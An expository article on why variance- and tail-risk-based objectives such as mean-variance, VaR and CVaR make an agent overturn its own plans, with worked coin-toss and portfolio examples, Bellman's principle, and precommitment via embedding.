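# Time inconsistency in risk-averse objectives and the stability of an agent's preferences

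## Risk-averse objectives and what time consistency means

An agent is time-inconsistent when the plan it judges best today no longer seems best later, even though its goal is the same and nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. Impatience is a familiar cause, as when a saver decides on Monday to put money aside on Tuesday, then spends it when Tuesday comes. Risk aversion can also be a cause. An investor who wants a high final result, but also wants that result to vary little or its worst cases to be mild, will often make a plan at the start and then want to abandon it halfway through. Economists have studied time inconsistency since the 1950s, but most of the work on which risk measures produce it dates from after 1999.

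### Gambles, trees and policies

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible results with a probability for each. For example, a venture might pay $100 with probability 0.7, $50 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.1, for a mean of $80. Gambles like this usually resolve in steps. Suppose the venture's product first has to pass a test. With probability 0.7 it passes, and the investor is certain to get $100. With probability 0.3 it fails, and the investor sells off the parts, which bring in $50 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. The final probabilities are the same as before.

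A decision tree shows these steps as branches. Chance determines the branch at some forks, and the agent chooses it at others. Suppose a dealer offers $30 in cash for the parts after a failed test. The investor now has a decision to make and needs a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do at each time in each situation that may arise. Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, describe a policy as a map from each time and state to an action. The venture allows two policies, "if the test fails, take the cash" and "if the test fails, sell the parts". The investor can choose one before the test, without knowing whether it will fail.

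### Two kinds of risk aversion

Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, gives each result x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent is risk-averse if its utility function u is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same mean. With u(x) = √x, the venture (leaving the dealer aside) has an expected utility of about 8.41, which is also the utility of a sure $70.80. That sum is the venture's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble.

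Independence is the axiom of the theory that matters most for planning. If an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, it must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C. In the tree, C is the branch where the test succeeds, so the agent's preference between $30 in cash and selling the parts cannot depend on whether a pass would have brought in $100 or $10,000.

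Many people break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the standard case, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.10·u($5m) to exceed 0.11·u($1m), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. The two pairs differ only in C, which is an 89% chance of nothing in the first pair and an 89% chance of $1 million in the second.

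Such choices may come from a different sort of caution. Suppose one coffee drinker cannot tolerate more than one cup, while another would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but will not give up a guaranteed minimum unless the possible gain is very valuable. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second drinker's attitude global sensitivity. Her caution concerns how the results of the whole gamble are spread out, not how much she values each cup. Expected utility theory can represent her preferences, if at all, only by giving her the first drinker's utility function.

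Objectives of this second kind apply a penalty or filter to the whole distribution of results. Four measures recur in the literature, much of which uses losses, where higher numbers are worse. The formulas below use gains.

**Variance** is the mean squared distance from the mean, Var[X] = E[(X − E[X])²]. For the venture, it is 1,100. The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, E[X] − (γ/2)Var[X]. With γ = 0.01, the venture scores 74.50.

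**Value at risk** (VaR) at level q is the highest result that the agent reaches or beats with probability at least 1 − q, or max{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ 1 − q}. At q = 0.2 it is $50, because the venture pays at least $50 with probability 0.9 but pays $100 with probability only 0.7. VaR ignores how far results fall below the threshold, so it would still be $50 if the worst result were a loss of $1,000 instead of zero.

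**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or average value at risk, repairs this by averaging the worst fraction q of outcomes. The worst fifth of the venture is half zeros and half fifties, so its CVaR is $25. With the $1,000 loss it would be −$475. The general formula is

CVaR_q[X] = max over m of { m − (1/q)·E[max(m − X, 0)] }

and the best m is the value at risk. The formula looks roundabout, but the textbook shortcut, "the mean of all results at or below the value at risk", goes wrong when results come in lumps. Here it would average the worst 30% and give $33.33.

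**The entropic risk measure** is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw):

−(1/α)·ln E[e^(−αX)]

With α = 0.01 the venture is worth $73.64. For small α the measure is close to the mean-variance objective with γ = α, which is why this value is near that objective's $74.50. The measure also ranks gambles in the same order as an expected utility does, so it obeys independence. That utility has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the agent treats a given gamble the same way whether the agent is rich or poor. The drawback is sensitivity to scale. *DP for dynamic risk measures*, a chapter of course notes updated in May 2026, points out that multiplying a gamble does not multiply its entropic value by the same factor. Two shares in the venture, paying out together, are worth $131.56 to this agent rather than $147.28, twice the value of one share, while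 the CVaR doubles.

All four depend only on the probability distribution of the final result, a property that mathematicians call law invariance. They therefore ignore when information about that result arrives. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) stress in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two payoffs can have the same distribution even if one resolves early and the other stays uncertain until the end.

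CVaR also violates independence, as Allais's lotteries show. An agent that maximizes the average of the worst 20% of outcomes strictly prefers the sure $1 million, because the worst 20% of the alternative averages $950,000. It is indifferent between the 10% and 11% chances of winning, because the worst 20% of outcomes pays nothing in either gamble. The two pairs of gambles differ only in the part shared within each pair, so independence requires the same preference in both.

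### Consistent rankings and consistent policies

"Time-consistent" has two senses, one for the way an agent ranks gambles and one for the plans it makes.

An agent's ranking of gambles is time-consistent if, whenever the agent will judge one gamble at least as good as another in every situation tomorrow, it already judges it at least as good today. Write V₀(A) for the value of gamble A now and V₁(A) for its value after tomorrow's news. Time consistency then requires that V₀(A) ≥ V₀(B) whenever V₁(A) ≥ V₁(B) in every situation. When money arrives along the way, *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies* (2026) applies the condition only to streams that are equal until the later date. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) describes a weaker condition, which compares each gamble only with zero. It requires that a gamble the agent would accept in every situation tomorrow also be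 acceptable today.

The full condition has an equivalent that is easier to check. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, for measures which rise when results improve, move dollar for dollar with sure money and give zero to nothing, a ranking is consistent exactly when

V₀(A) = V₀(V₁(A))

A time-consistent agent can price a gamble in two steps. It first prices the gamble as it will look after each possible piece of news, then prices a new gamble whose outcomes are those prices. The result must equal the price of the original gamble computed in one step. Consistency requires this because tomorrow the agent will be indifferent, in every situation, between A and a sure payment of V₁(A), so it must also be indifferent today. Conversely, the condition implies consistency because if V₁(A) is at least V₁(B) in every situation, pricing V₁(A) and V₁(B) today preserves that order.

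The venture, without the dealer, gives the following values, where the two-step figure prices it first after the test and then from the start.

| Measure | In one go | In two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Entropic, α = 0.01 | 73.64 | 73.64 |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.01 | 74.50 | 74.10 |
| VaR, q = 0.2 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | 25.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the problem with valuing the venture in stages. After a failed test, there is a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. This covers the whole worst fifth of outcomes, so the agent values the parts at zero. At the start, the chance of ending up with those parts is 0.3, which again covers the worst fifth, so the agent values the whole venture at zero. Valued in a single step, the same venture was worth $25.

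A single gamble can show that a risk measure is time-inconsistent, but not that it is time-consistent. The mean is time-consistent because it obeys the tower rule, under which the average of the averages after the news equals the overall average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the entropic measure inherits this rule because it is built on a single expectation, and that a tail measure's evaluation today can contradict its evaluations tomorrow with no new information.

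In the second sense, a policy is time-consistent if, at each later point, the agent would still choose the rest of it. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) shows that if the ranking is time-consistent and only one policy is best, that policy is time-consistent too. If it were not, the agent would at some point prefer another continuation. Replacing the rest of the policy with that continuation would give a new policy at least as good from the start, so the original would not be the only best one.

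This can fail when plans tie. Suppose a firm cares only about its worst possible cost. On one branch it will choose a cost between 1 and 2, and on the other a cost between 4 and 8. If it chooses 4 on the expensive branch, its worst possible cost is 4 whatever it chooses on the cheap one, so a plan to spend more than 1 on the cheap branch still ties for best. Once the firm is on the cheap branch, though, it prefers to spend 1. Shapiro and Pichler rule out such cases by also requiring that what is strictly better later be strictly better now.

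All of this assumes some objective for the later dates. The natural choice is to apply the same formula to whatever can still happen, because then it makes sense to say that the agent's goal has not changed. Shapiro and Pichler warn that one can make any problem time-consistent by tailoring the later objectives to it.

### Bellman's principle

Planning methods rely heavily on consistency. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman stated his principle of optimality, that whatever the first state and first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. A tree can therefore be solved backwards from the end. An investor who cares only about the mean starts at the failed test, compares $33.33 from selling the parts with the dealer's $30, chooses to sell the parts, and writes 33.33 at that fork. The investor then treats the fork as a result worth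 $33.33, so the mean for the whole venture is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 33.33 = 80. With twenty yes-or-no forks, this method takes twenty comparisons instead of a search through more than a million policies.

The shortcut works only if the choice that looks best at the fork is the one the agent wants, from the start, to make there. Independence guarantees this, but a penalty on the whole distribution does not, because the value of a choice at one fork then depends on what would have happened on the other branches. Variance fails the tower rule, and Chen and Zhou conclude that Bellman's principle no longer holds in the mean-variance problem. For measures that do satisfy the recursion, Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera (2016) note in *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* that the recursion is close to Bellman's principle.

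### Risk and impatience

The more familiar source of inconsistency is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. It can take 16 on Tuesday or wait for 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. Under exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor δ, this reversal cannot happen, because δ·16 exceeds δ²·30 exactly when 16 exceeds δ·30. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits the economist Robert Strotz with proving that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent form among discount functions that depend only on the delay.

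That example involves no chance. Risk-averse objectives can be inconsistent even when every payoff falls on the same final day, and the inconsistency disappears once nothing is uncertain. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, trace the difference to the objective's formula. An objective can be inconsistent because its terms refer to the date or state from which the agent evaluates, as in non-exponential discounting, or because it is not linear in an expected value. Mean-variance is inconsistent for the second reason, since Var[X] = E[X²] − (E[X])² contains the square of a mean. Neither reason applies to Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast before he hears the sirens. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses, the song changes what he wants. From here on, the subject is inconsistency that comes from attitudes to risk, in an agent whose goal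 does not change.

Strotz's 1956 paper on discounting also introduced the terms for how such an agent may behave. A naive agent re-optimises at each moment without foreseeing that it will do so again. A precommitter chooses the plan that is best at the start and makes sure its later self follows it. A consistent planner cannot bind itself, so it chooses the best present action given what its later selves will do.

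## Why variance and tail-risk objectives overturn their own plans

A single coin toss can make a risk-averse agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent gets nothing if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent chooses between $1 for sure and a second fair toss that pays $4 or nothing. Before the first toss, the agent compares the policies "if tails, take the dollar" and "if tails, gamble".

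### The reversal under mean-variance

Suppose the agent maximises E[X] − 0.2·Var[X], the mean-variance objective with γ = 0.4. Viewed from the start, the plan to take the dollar pays $1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Its mean and the mean of its squares are both 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25 and its score is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. The plan to gamble pays $4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and the mean of its squares is 16/4 = 4, so its variance is 4 − 1² = 3 and its score is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.40. The agent plans to take the dollar because that plan has the higher score.

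Now the coin lands tails. The dollar is certain, so it has no variance and scores 1. The gamble pays $4 or nothing with equal chances, which gives a mean of 2, a mean square of 8, a variance of 8 − 2² = 4 and a score of 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, so the agent gambles. It is still using the same formula, and it knew before the toss that the coin might land tails. Switching to the gamble lowers the score computed before the toss by 0.05, so the agent would have paid up to five cents at that point to commit itself to the dollar.

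The agent reverses its plan only if it multiplies the variance by more than about 0.18 but less than 0.25. With a smaller multiplier it gambles at both dates, and with a larger one it takes the dollar at both. A time-inconsistent objective therefore need not lead to a reversal in every problem.

### The spread between the branches

The law of total variance shows where the disagreement comes from. It splits the variance of the final result into two parts:

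Var[X] = E[Var[X | coin]] + Var[E[X | coin]]

The first part is the average variance remaining after the toss. The second is the variance of the branch means, which measures how far apart those means are. If the agent plans to gamble, the variance after the toss is 0 on heads and 4 on tails, which averages 2. The branch means are 0 and 2, with a variance of 1, so the total is 3, as before. If the agent plans to take the dollar, no variance remains after the toss, and the branch means of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25.

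The agent's score before the toss is therefore the average of its scores after the toss, minus a penalty on the spread between the branches:

V₀ = E[V₁] − 0.2·Var[E[X | coin]]

The later scores average (0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6 for the gamble and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the dollar. On those figures alone, the agent would plan to gamble. But the penalty for spread between the branches subtracts 0.2 from the gamble and only 0.05 from the dollar, which brings the scores to 0.40 and 0.45. The gamble's penalty is larger because gambling raises the good branch's average payoff, which widens the gap between it and the bad branch. The later self is just as averse to variance, but once tails has come up only one branch is left, so it penalises only the variance within that branch.

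The best plan for tails therefore depends on what heads would have paid. Suppose heads pays $2 instead of nothing. Taking the dollar on tails then gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 1.45. Gambling gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, for a score of 1.6. The agent now plans to gamble, although nothing about the tails branch has changed. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro rules this out by defining time consistency as the requirement that the best decision at any point not depend on events the agent already knows cannot happen. He adds that an agent can still carry out a plan that fails this requirement.

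### The tail fraction applied afresh

CVaR has no variance term, but it produces the same reversal. Suppose the agent maximises the average of the worst 80% of outcomes. If it plans to take the dollar, half of all outcomes pay nothing and half pay $1. The worst 80% then consists of all the $0 outcomes and 0.3 of probability from the $1 outcomes, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 0.375. If it plans to gamble, three quarters of outcomes pay nothing, and the worst 80% includes only 0.05 of probability from the $4 outcomes. The CVaR is then (0.75 × 0 + 0.05 × 4)/0.8 = 0.25, so the agent plans to take the dollar.

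After tails, the dollar is worth 1. The gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the worst 80% of its outcomes consists of a 0.5 probability of getting 0 and a 0.3 probability of getting 4. Its CVaR is therefore (0.3 × 4)/0.8 = 1.5, and the agent gambles because this is more than 1.

In both calculations the agent ignores the best 20% of outcomes, but that 20% covers a different share of the tails branch each time. Before the toss, all of the ignored outcomes lie on the tails branch. Since that branch has a probability of only 0.5, ignoring 0.2 leaves 0.3, or the worst 60% of the branch. Averaged over that 60%, the dollar is worth 1 and the gamble is worth (0.1 × 4)/0.6 = 0.67. After tails, the agent averages over the worst 80% of the branch instead. This includes more of the payoffs of 4, so the gamble's value rises to 1.5.

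As with variance, raising the prize for heads changes the plan. If heads pays $2, some of the ignored outcomes are on the heads branch, and the gamble, evaluated from the start, is worth 1.5, compared with 1.375 for the dollar.

Shapiro traces the problem to the threshold m in the formula for CVaR. Once m is fixed, the agent only minimizes its average shortfall below m, which is an ordinary expected-value problem. But the agent chooses m at the start, taking every branch into account. In the coin tree, the best plan uses m = 1. An agent that kept this threshold after tails would give no credit for winnings above $1 and would take the dollar. The later self instead recalculates CVaR from scratch, and the best threshold for the gamble is now 4.

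This also suggests that we can compute the original plan by working backwards if we carry the threshold along as part of the agent's situation. *On the dynamic representation of some time-inconsistent risk measures* (Backhoff Veraguas and Tangpi, 2018) uses a related method, with a different extra variable, to calculate CVaR step by step. Neither method changes what a later self prefers if that self restarts the calculation.

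### Early demonstrations

*Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Boda and Filar, 2006) gave an early example in which CVaR is not time-consistent over several stages, and proposed another measure for long-term investment. Value at risk can also be time-inconsistent. With q = 0.6 in the coin tree, the agent judges a plan by the highest result it reaches with probability at least 0.4. Before the toss, this is $1 for the plan to take the dollar and $0 for the plan to gamble, which wins the $4 with probability only 0.25. After tails, the gamble wins with probability 0.5, so its value at risk is $4 and the agent prefers to gamble.

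Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) give a general test in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, and warn about CVaR under its older name, Tail-Value-at-Risk. They study measures that value a gamble at its lowest mean over a set of "test probabilities", which are alternative views of how likely each outcome is. CVaR over the worst 80% is one such measure, and its test probabilities can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 1/0.8 = 1.25.

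A set of test probabilities is stable if using one member up to some date and another from then on always gives a member of the set. Artzner and colleagues prove that stability is equivalent to time consistency and to Bellman's principle. The coin tree shows that CVaR's set is not stable. One permitted test probability raises the chance of tails on the first toss from 0.5 to 0.625, and another does the same for the chance of losing the second toss. Switching from the first to the second after the first toss raises the chance of tails followed by a loss from 0.25 to about 0.39, a factor of 1.56, which is over the limit.

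In the coin tree, the agent changes its mind only if the coin lands tails. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which the agent changes its mind whatever happens. A process moves up or down twice, and the chance of moving up is the same both times, either 0.4 or 0.6. The agent does not know which and assumes the worse. It pays 100 if the two moves differ and nothing if they match. At the start, the chance that the moves will differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under both assumptions, so the expected cost is 48 and the agent prefers the gamble to paying a sure 50. After an up move, the agent assumes the chance of moving up is 0.4, and after a down move it assumes 0.6. Either way, the expected cost is now 60, so the agent would rather pay the 50.

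### Linearity in probabilities

Hu and Zhou (2024) explain in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* that mean-variance objectives are time-inconsistent because variance is not linear in the probabilities. They note that cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people distort probabilities before weighing outcomes by them, is also nonlinear in the probabilities.

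If an objective is linear in the probabilities, its value before the toss is the average of its values on heads and tails. Both policies have the same value on heads, so the agent ranks them by their values on tails, as it will after the toss. Variance can't be split this way because it includes the square of the overall mean. If the branch means are h and t, that square is (h/2 + t/2)², which contains the product ht/2, so each branch's contribution depends on the other's mean. CVaR can't be split either, because which outcomes on one branch fall in the worst 80% depends on the outcomes on the other. Allais's lotteries exposed the same failure of independence, which here can change the agent's ranking of the policies over time.

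Expected exponential utility is linear in the probabilities, so an agent that maximizes it cannot reverse its plan. With u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), the utility of nothing is zero. After tails, the dollar scores u(1) and the gamble scores u(4)/2. Before the toss, each policy reaches these results only half the time, so the scores are u(1)/2 and u(4)/4. Halving both scores leaves their order unchanged for any α. The agent gambles at both dates when α = 0.4 and takes the dollar at both when α = 1, with the switch at about α = 0.61. Any other utility function with u(0) = 0 would give the same halving, and adding a constant to a utility function does not affect its rankings, so the argument does not depend on the exponential form.

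| Objective | Dollar, before the toss | Gamble, before the toss | Dollar, after tails | Gamble, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.2 × variance | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Value at risk, q = 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.200 | 0.330 | 0.399 |

The entropic risk measure cannot reverse either, since it ranks gambles in the same order as expected exponential utility.

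### A trade-off that moves

In the coin tree, the later self would follow the original plan if it were more cautious. After tails, it would prefer the dollar to the gamble under mean-variance if the penalty were above 0.25, and under CVaR if it averaged over less than the worst two thirds of outcomes. Both policies are efficient at both dates, meaning that neither has both a higher mean and a lower variance than the other. The agent's change of mind is therefore a move along the efficient frontier, the set of best available combinations of mean and risk.

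Kováčová and Rudloff (2018), in *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem*, build on this idea by keeping mean and risk as two separate quantities and computing the whole frontier, instead of combining them into one score. They prove that today's frontier follows from tomorrow's frontiers, which is a Bellman principle for sets of values instead of single numbers. A plan that is efficient at the start remains at least weakly efficient at every later point, so no alternative improves both the mean and the risk. In one example they solve a two-asset problem with 2,500 trading periods, about ten years of daily trading. But their proof assumes that the risk measure is itself time-consistent, which excludes variance and ordinary CVaR.

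Kováčová and Rudloff show that each efficient plan is optimal at every date if the weights on mean and risk change in a suitable way with time and events. They argue that changing the weights is reasonable. The investor chooses an attitude to risk once, at the start. If the market then does well, the investor has already earned part of the hoped-for return, so the weight on the rest should change.

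For variance, Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, work out such a weight in a simple continuous-time market. An investor with starting wealth x₀ maximises E[X] − Var[X]/(2c) at a final date T, where a larger c means more tolerance for risk. At each moment the investor chooses how much to bet, and a bet of size u earns u per unit of time on average, with random fluctuations in proportion to u. The best plan from the start is to bet

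x₀ + c·e^T − x

when wealth is x. The plan in effect sets a target of x₀ + c·e^T and bets the remaining distance to it, so the investor bets less after gains. An investor who starts the calculation again at time t sets a new target, and bets c·e^(T−t) at that moment, however much money it has made or lost.

The two agree if the investor replaces c at time t with

c_t = c·e^t − e^(t−T)·(X_t − x₀)

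where X_t is wealth at time t under the original plan. For example, let c = 1 and T = 1, and suppose that the investor is 2 ahead halfway through. The original plan now calls for a bet of 0.72, but the recalculated plan calls for 1.65. To stay with the original plan, the investor must cut its risk tolerance from 1 to 0.44. If it has gained nothing by then, the original plan calls for 2.72, and the tolerance must rise to 1.65. İşeri and Zhang (2023), in *Set-valued Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, reach the same formula by a different route and prove that the problem becomes time-consistent with it. At any given time, the penalty on variance is higher the more the investor has gained. The coin tree follows the same pattern, since tails is the good outcome and the penalty has to rise after it.

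How much this achieves depends on whether an agent with a changing penalty still has the same goal. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that they construct c_t from the optimal plan itself. This is close to what Shapiro and Pichler warned about, which was tailoring later objectives to fit the plan. Kováčová and Rudloff reply that the changing weight expresses one original choice. That may be a good reason for an investor to adopt a changing weight, but an agent whose penalty stays at 0.2 will still gamble after tails.

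### Rejecting a free chance of gain

Mean-variance has another defect, which appears even with a single decision date. Suppose the agent is offered a free gamble that pays $20 or nothing with equal chances. The mean is 10 and the variance is 100, so with the same penalty as before the gamble scores 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. Refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses, although the gamble cannot leave it worse off and may leave it $20 richer. More generally, an even chance of a prize G or nothing scores G/2 − G²/20. This score rises until the prize reaches $5, then falls, and is negative for any prize above $10.

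An objective respects dominance if it never ranks a gamble below one that pays the same or less in every case. Dominance and time consistency are independent requirements. CVaR respects dominance but is time-inconsistent. Expected quadratic utility, with u(x) = x − 0.2x², is time-consistent because it is linear in the probabilities, but it violates dominance. It gives $20 a utility of −60, and an agent maximizing it also turns down the free gamble.

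A repaired version, monotone mean-variance, gives a gamble the best mean-variance score the agent could get by throwing away part of its winnings. For the $20 gamble, the agent does best to keep only $5 of the prize, which scores 1.25, so it accepts. But Backhoff Veraguas and Tangpi list monotone mean-variance among the time-inconsistent measures, along with CVaR, and the coin tree shows the inconsistency. Before the toss, the agent would keep $3.33 of the $4 prize, which raises the gamble's score from 0.40 to about 0.42, still below the dollar's 0.45. After tails, it would throw nothing away, so the gamble still scores 1.2 and the dollar 1.

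The two defects can also occur together. Suppose that after tails the agent can take either $1 or $20 for sure. Before the toss, planning to take $1 scores 0.45 and planning to take $20 scores −10, because the larger sum makes the payoffs after heads and tails so different. The agent therefore plans to take $1. After tails, neither sum has any variance, so no change to the penalty can make $1 the better choice. İşeri and Zhang's investor avoids this problem because its wealth always stays below the target under the optimal plan.

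## Commit to the first plan and bind the future self

The mean-variance agent in the coin tree would pay up to five cents before the first toss to commit itself to the dollar, because a sure payment lowers the mean by the amount paid and leaves the variance unchanged. It could commit by having the second toss removed, for example. The CVaR agent would pay up to 12.5 cents, the difference between its scores of 0.375 and 0.25.

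A time-consistent agent would never pay to lose an option, since it can always leave the option unused. But an agent that expects to overturn its own plan can get a better result, judged by its current preferences, if it has fewer options later. Institut Louis Bachelier's *perception risk and long term decision making* gives the example of Ulysses, who rules out joining the sirens so that he can hear their song without drowning.

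### The case for the first plan

The argument for precommitment is that the precommitter picks the highest-scoring policy from a fixed set at the start. An agent that re-optimises as it goes, or one that plans around its later selves, also ends up carrying out a policy from that set, so it cannot score higher. Elena Vigna of the University of Turin, comparing the three approaches for a mean-variance investor, calls the superiority of precommitment a "well-known obvious result".

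Before the toss, an agent can judge its options only by its present standard. By that standard, binding its later self to the plan is another good choice, like buying insurance, even if the first self is no wiser than the later one.

But the later self can say the same about its own choice. After tails, it scores the dollar at 1 and the gamble at 1.2, so it would pay up to 20 cents to get out of the plan. Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, distinguishes two properties that are usually lumped together as "time consistency". One is whether the rest of a plan is still the best available at a given date, and the other is whether the agent acts on the preferences it has at that date. With a nonlinear objective such as mean-variance, precommitment guarantees both only at the starting date.

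Economists who study government policy have the same worry, since a government may gain from making a promise today and from breaking it tomorrow. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, note that the usual advice is to commit to whatever is best as judged from the initial period. They look instead for a weaker standard that a policy could meet at every date. Chen and Zhou go further and argue that it makes no sense to rank the precommitter above the other types of agent, because there is no uniform criterion for comparing them. That seems right for an outside observer, but an agent at the start does have a criterion, and it favours commitment.

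### Replacing the variance with a target

The agent must find the best plan before committing to it, but Bellman's method of working backwards does not apply directly to variance. Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, solved the mean-variance problem for an investor who trades at fixed dates, and Zhou and Li (2000), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, solved it for one who trades continuously. Both used a method called embedding, which replaces the mean-variance problem with one from a family of problems that Bellman's method can handle.

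The swap works because variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number m, and the best m is the mean. If λ is the multiplier on variance, then

E[X] − λ·Var[X] = max over m of E[X − λ(X − m)²]

Once m is fixed, the right-hand side is the expected value of a function of the final result, so the agent can solve the tree backwards. Completing the square turns the function into a constant minus λ(X − g)², where g = m + 1/(2λ). The agent therefore minimises the expected squared distance between its final wealth and a fixed target g. As Cong and Oosterlee (2016), in *On pre-commitment aspects of a time-consistent strategy for a mean-variance investor*, state the theorem, the best mean-variance plan also solves this second problem when

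g = 1/(2λ) + the expected final wealth under that plan

In the coin tree, λ is 0.2 and the plan to take the dollar has a mean of 0.5, so the target is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. Before the toss, the expected squared distance from 3 is 6.5 for the dollar and 7 for the gamble. After tails, it is 4 for the dollar and 5 for the gamble. The dollar is closer both times, so an agent that pursues this target has no reason to change its mind.

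But the target depends on the mean of the best plan, which the agent does not know until it has found that plan. The agent can try many targets, solve the tree for each one, and keep the plan with the best mean-variance score. In the coin tree, any target below 3.5 leads to the dollar and any target above 3.5 leads to the gamble, so the agent has only two plans to compare. Cui, Li and Shi, in *Better Than Pre-committed Optimal Mean-Variance Policy in a Jump Diffusion Market*, avoid the search. They treat expected wealth and the gap between actual and expected wealth as two separate quantities that the investor controls, and apply a version of Bellman's method to the pair.

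### The policy with one stock

Suppose an investor can put money in a bank at interest rate r or in one stock with expected return μ and volatility σ, and can trade at any moment until a final date T. With the objective E[X] − (γ/2)Var[X], the committed policy at time t and wealth x is to hold this much in the stock:

((μ − r)/σ²) · (g·e^(−r(T−t)) − x)

The target is

g = x₀·e^(rT) + (1/γ)·e^(ρT), with ρ = ((μ − r)/σ)²

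where x₀ is starting wealth. The second bracket in the policy is the distance between the investor's wealth and the sum that would grow to the target if it stayed in the bank. The investor bets a fixed multiple of that distance. In the market of Karnam and colleagues, where r is zero and the multiple is one, the formula reduces to the bet x₀ + c·e^T − x.

Take an investor with $100,000, ten years to go, a stock that returns 7% with 20% volatility, and a bank that pays 2%. Measure money in thousands of dollars and let γ = 0.024. The target comes to about $200,000 and the multiple is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. The investor starts with about $80,000 in the stock. After five years, the holding depends on how things have gone:

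| Wealth after five years | Stock under the committed plan | Stock after a fresh calculation |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $126,000 | $64,000 |
| $100,000 | $101,000 | $64,000 |
| $150,000 | $39,000 | $64,000 |

The committed investor takes more risk after losses and less after gains, because the plan still penalises the spread between branches. A larger bet after a loss raises the average result on a bad branch and brings it closer to the good ones, while a smaller bet after a gain keeps a good branch from rising further above the others. The squared distance from the target produces the same behaviour, because an investor close to the target gains little from another dollar and loses more from a shortfall.

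Menoncin and Vigna (2020), in *Mean-variance dynamic optimality for DC pension schemes*, describe committing as having a constant target and re-optimising as having a moving one. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) finds that the committed investor tends to take more risk over long horizons than a consistent planner does.

The plan is hard to follow in bad times. With $80,000 left, the investor has to borrow $46,000 to buy stock, even though an investor planning afresh at that point would hold half as much stock. The formula above also assumes that the investor can borrow to invest, which many savers cannot do. An investor who cannot borrow can still look for the best committed plan, but usually has to compute it numerically.

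### A utility function with a date on it

Once the agent has committed, it behaves in every later situation as an expected-utility maximiser. In the coin tree, m is 0.5, and the function X − 0.2(X − 0.5)² gives the same rankings as the utility function

u(x) = 1.2x − 0.2x²

After tails, the dollar has a utility of 1.0. The gamble pays $4 half the time, and u(4) = 1.6, so its expected utility is 0.8 and the agent sticks with the dollar. The agent's objective is now linear in the probabilities, so it no longer reverses its choice.

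CVaR works the same way. If the agent fixes the threshold m in the formula for CVaR, known as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, what remains is the expected value of

u(x) = m − (1/q)·max(m − x, 0)

In the coin tree, m is 1 and q is 0.8, so $0 has a utility of −0.25, while $1 and $4 both have a utility of 1. After tails, the gamble's expected utility is 0.375 and the dollar's is 1, so the bound agent takes the dollar.

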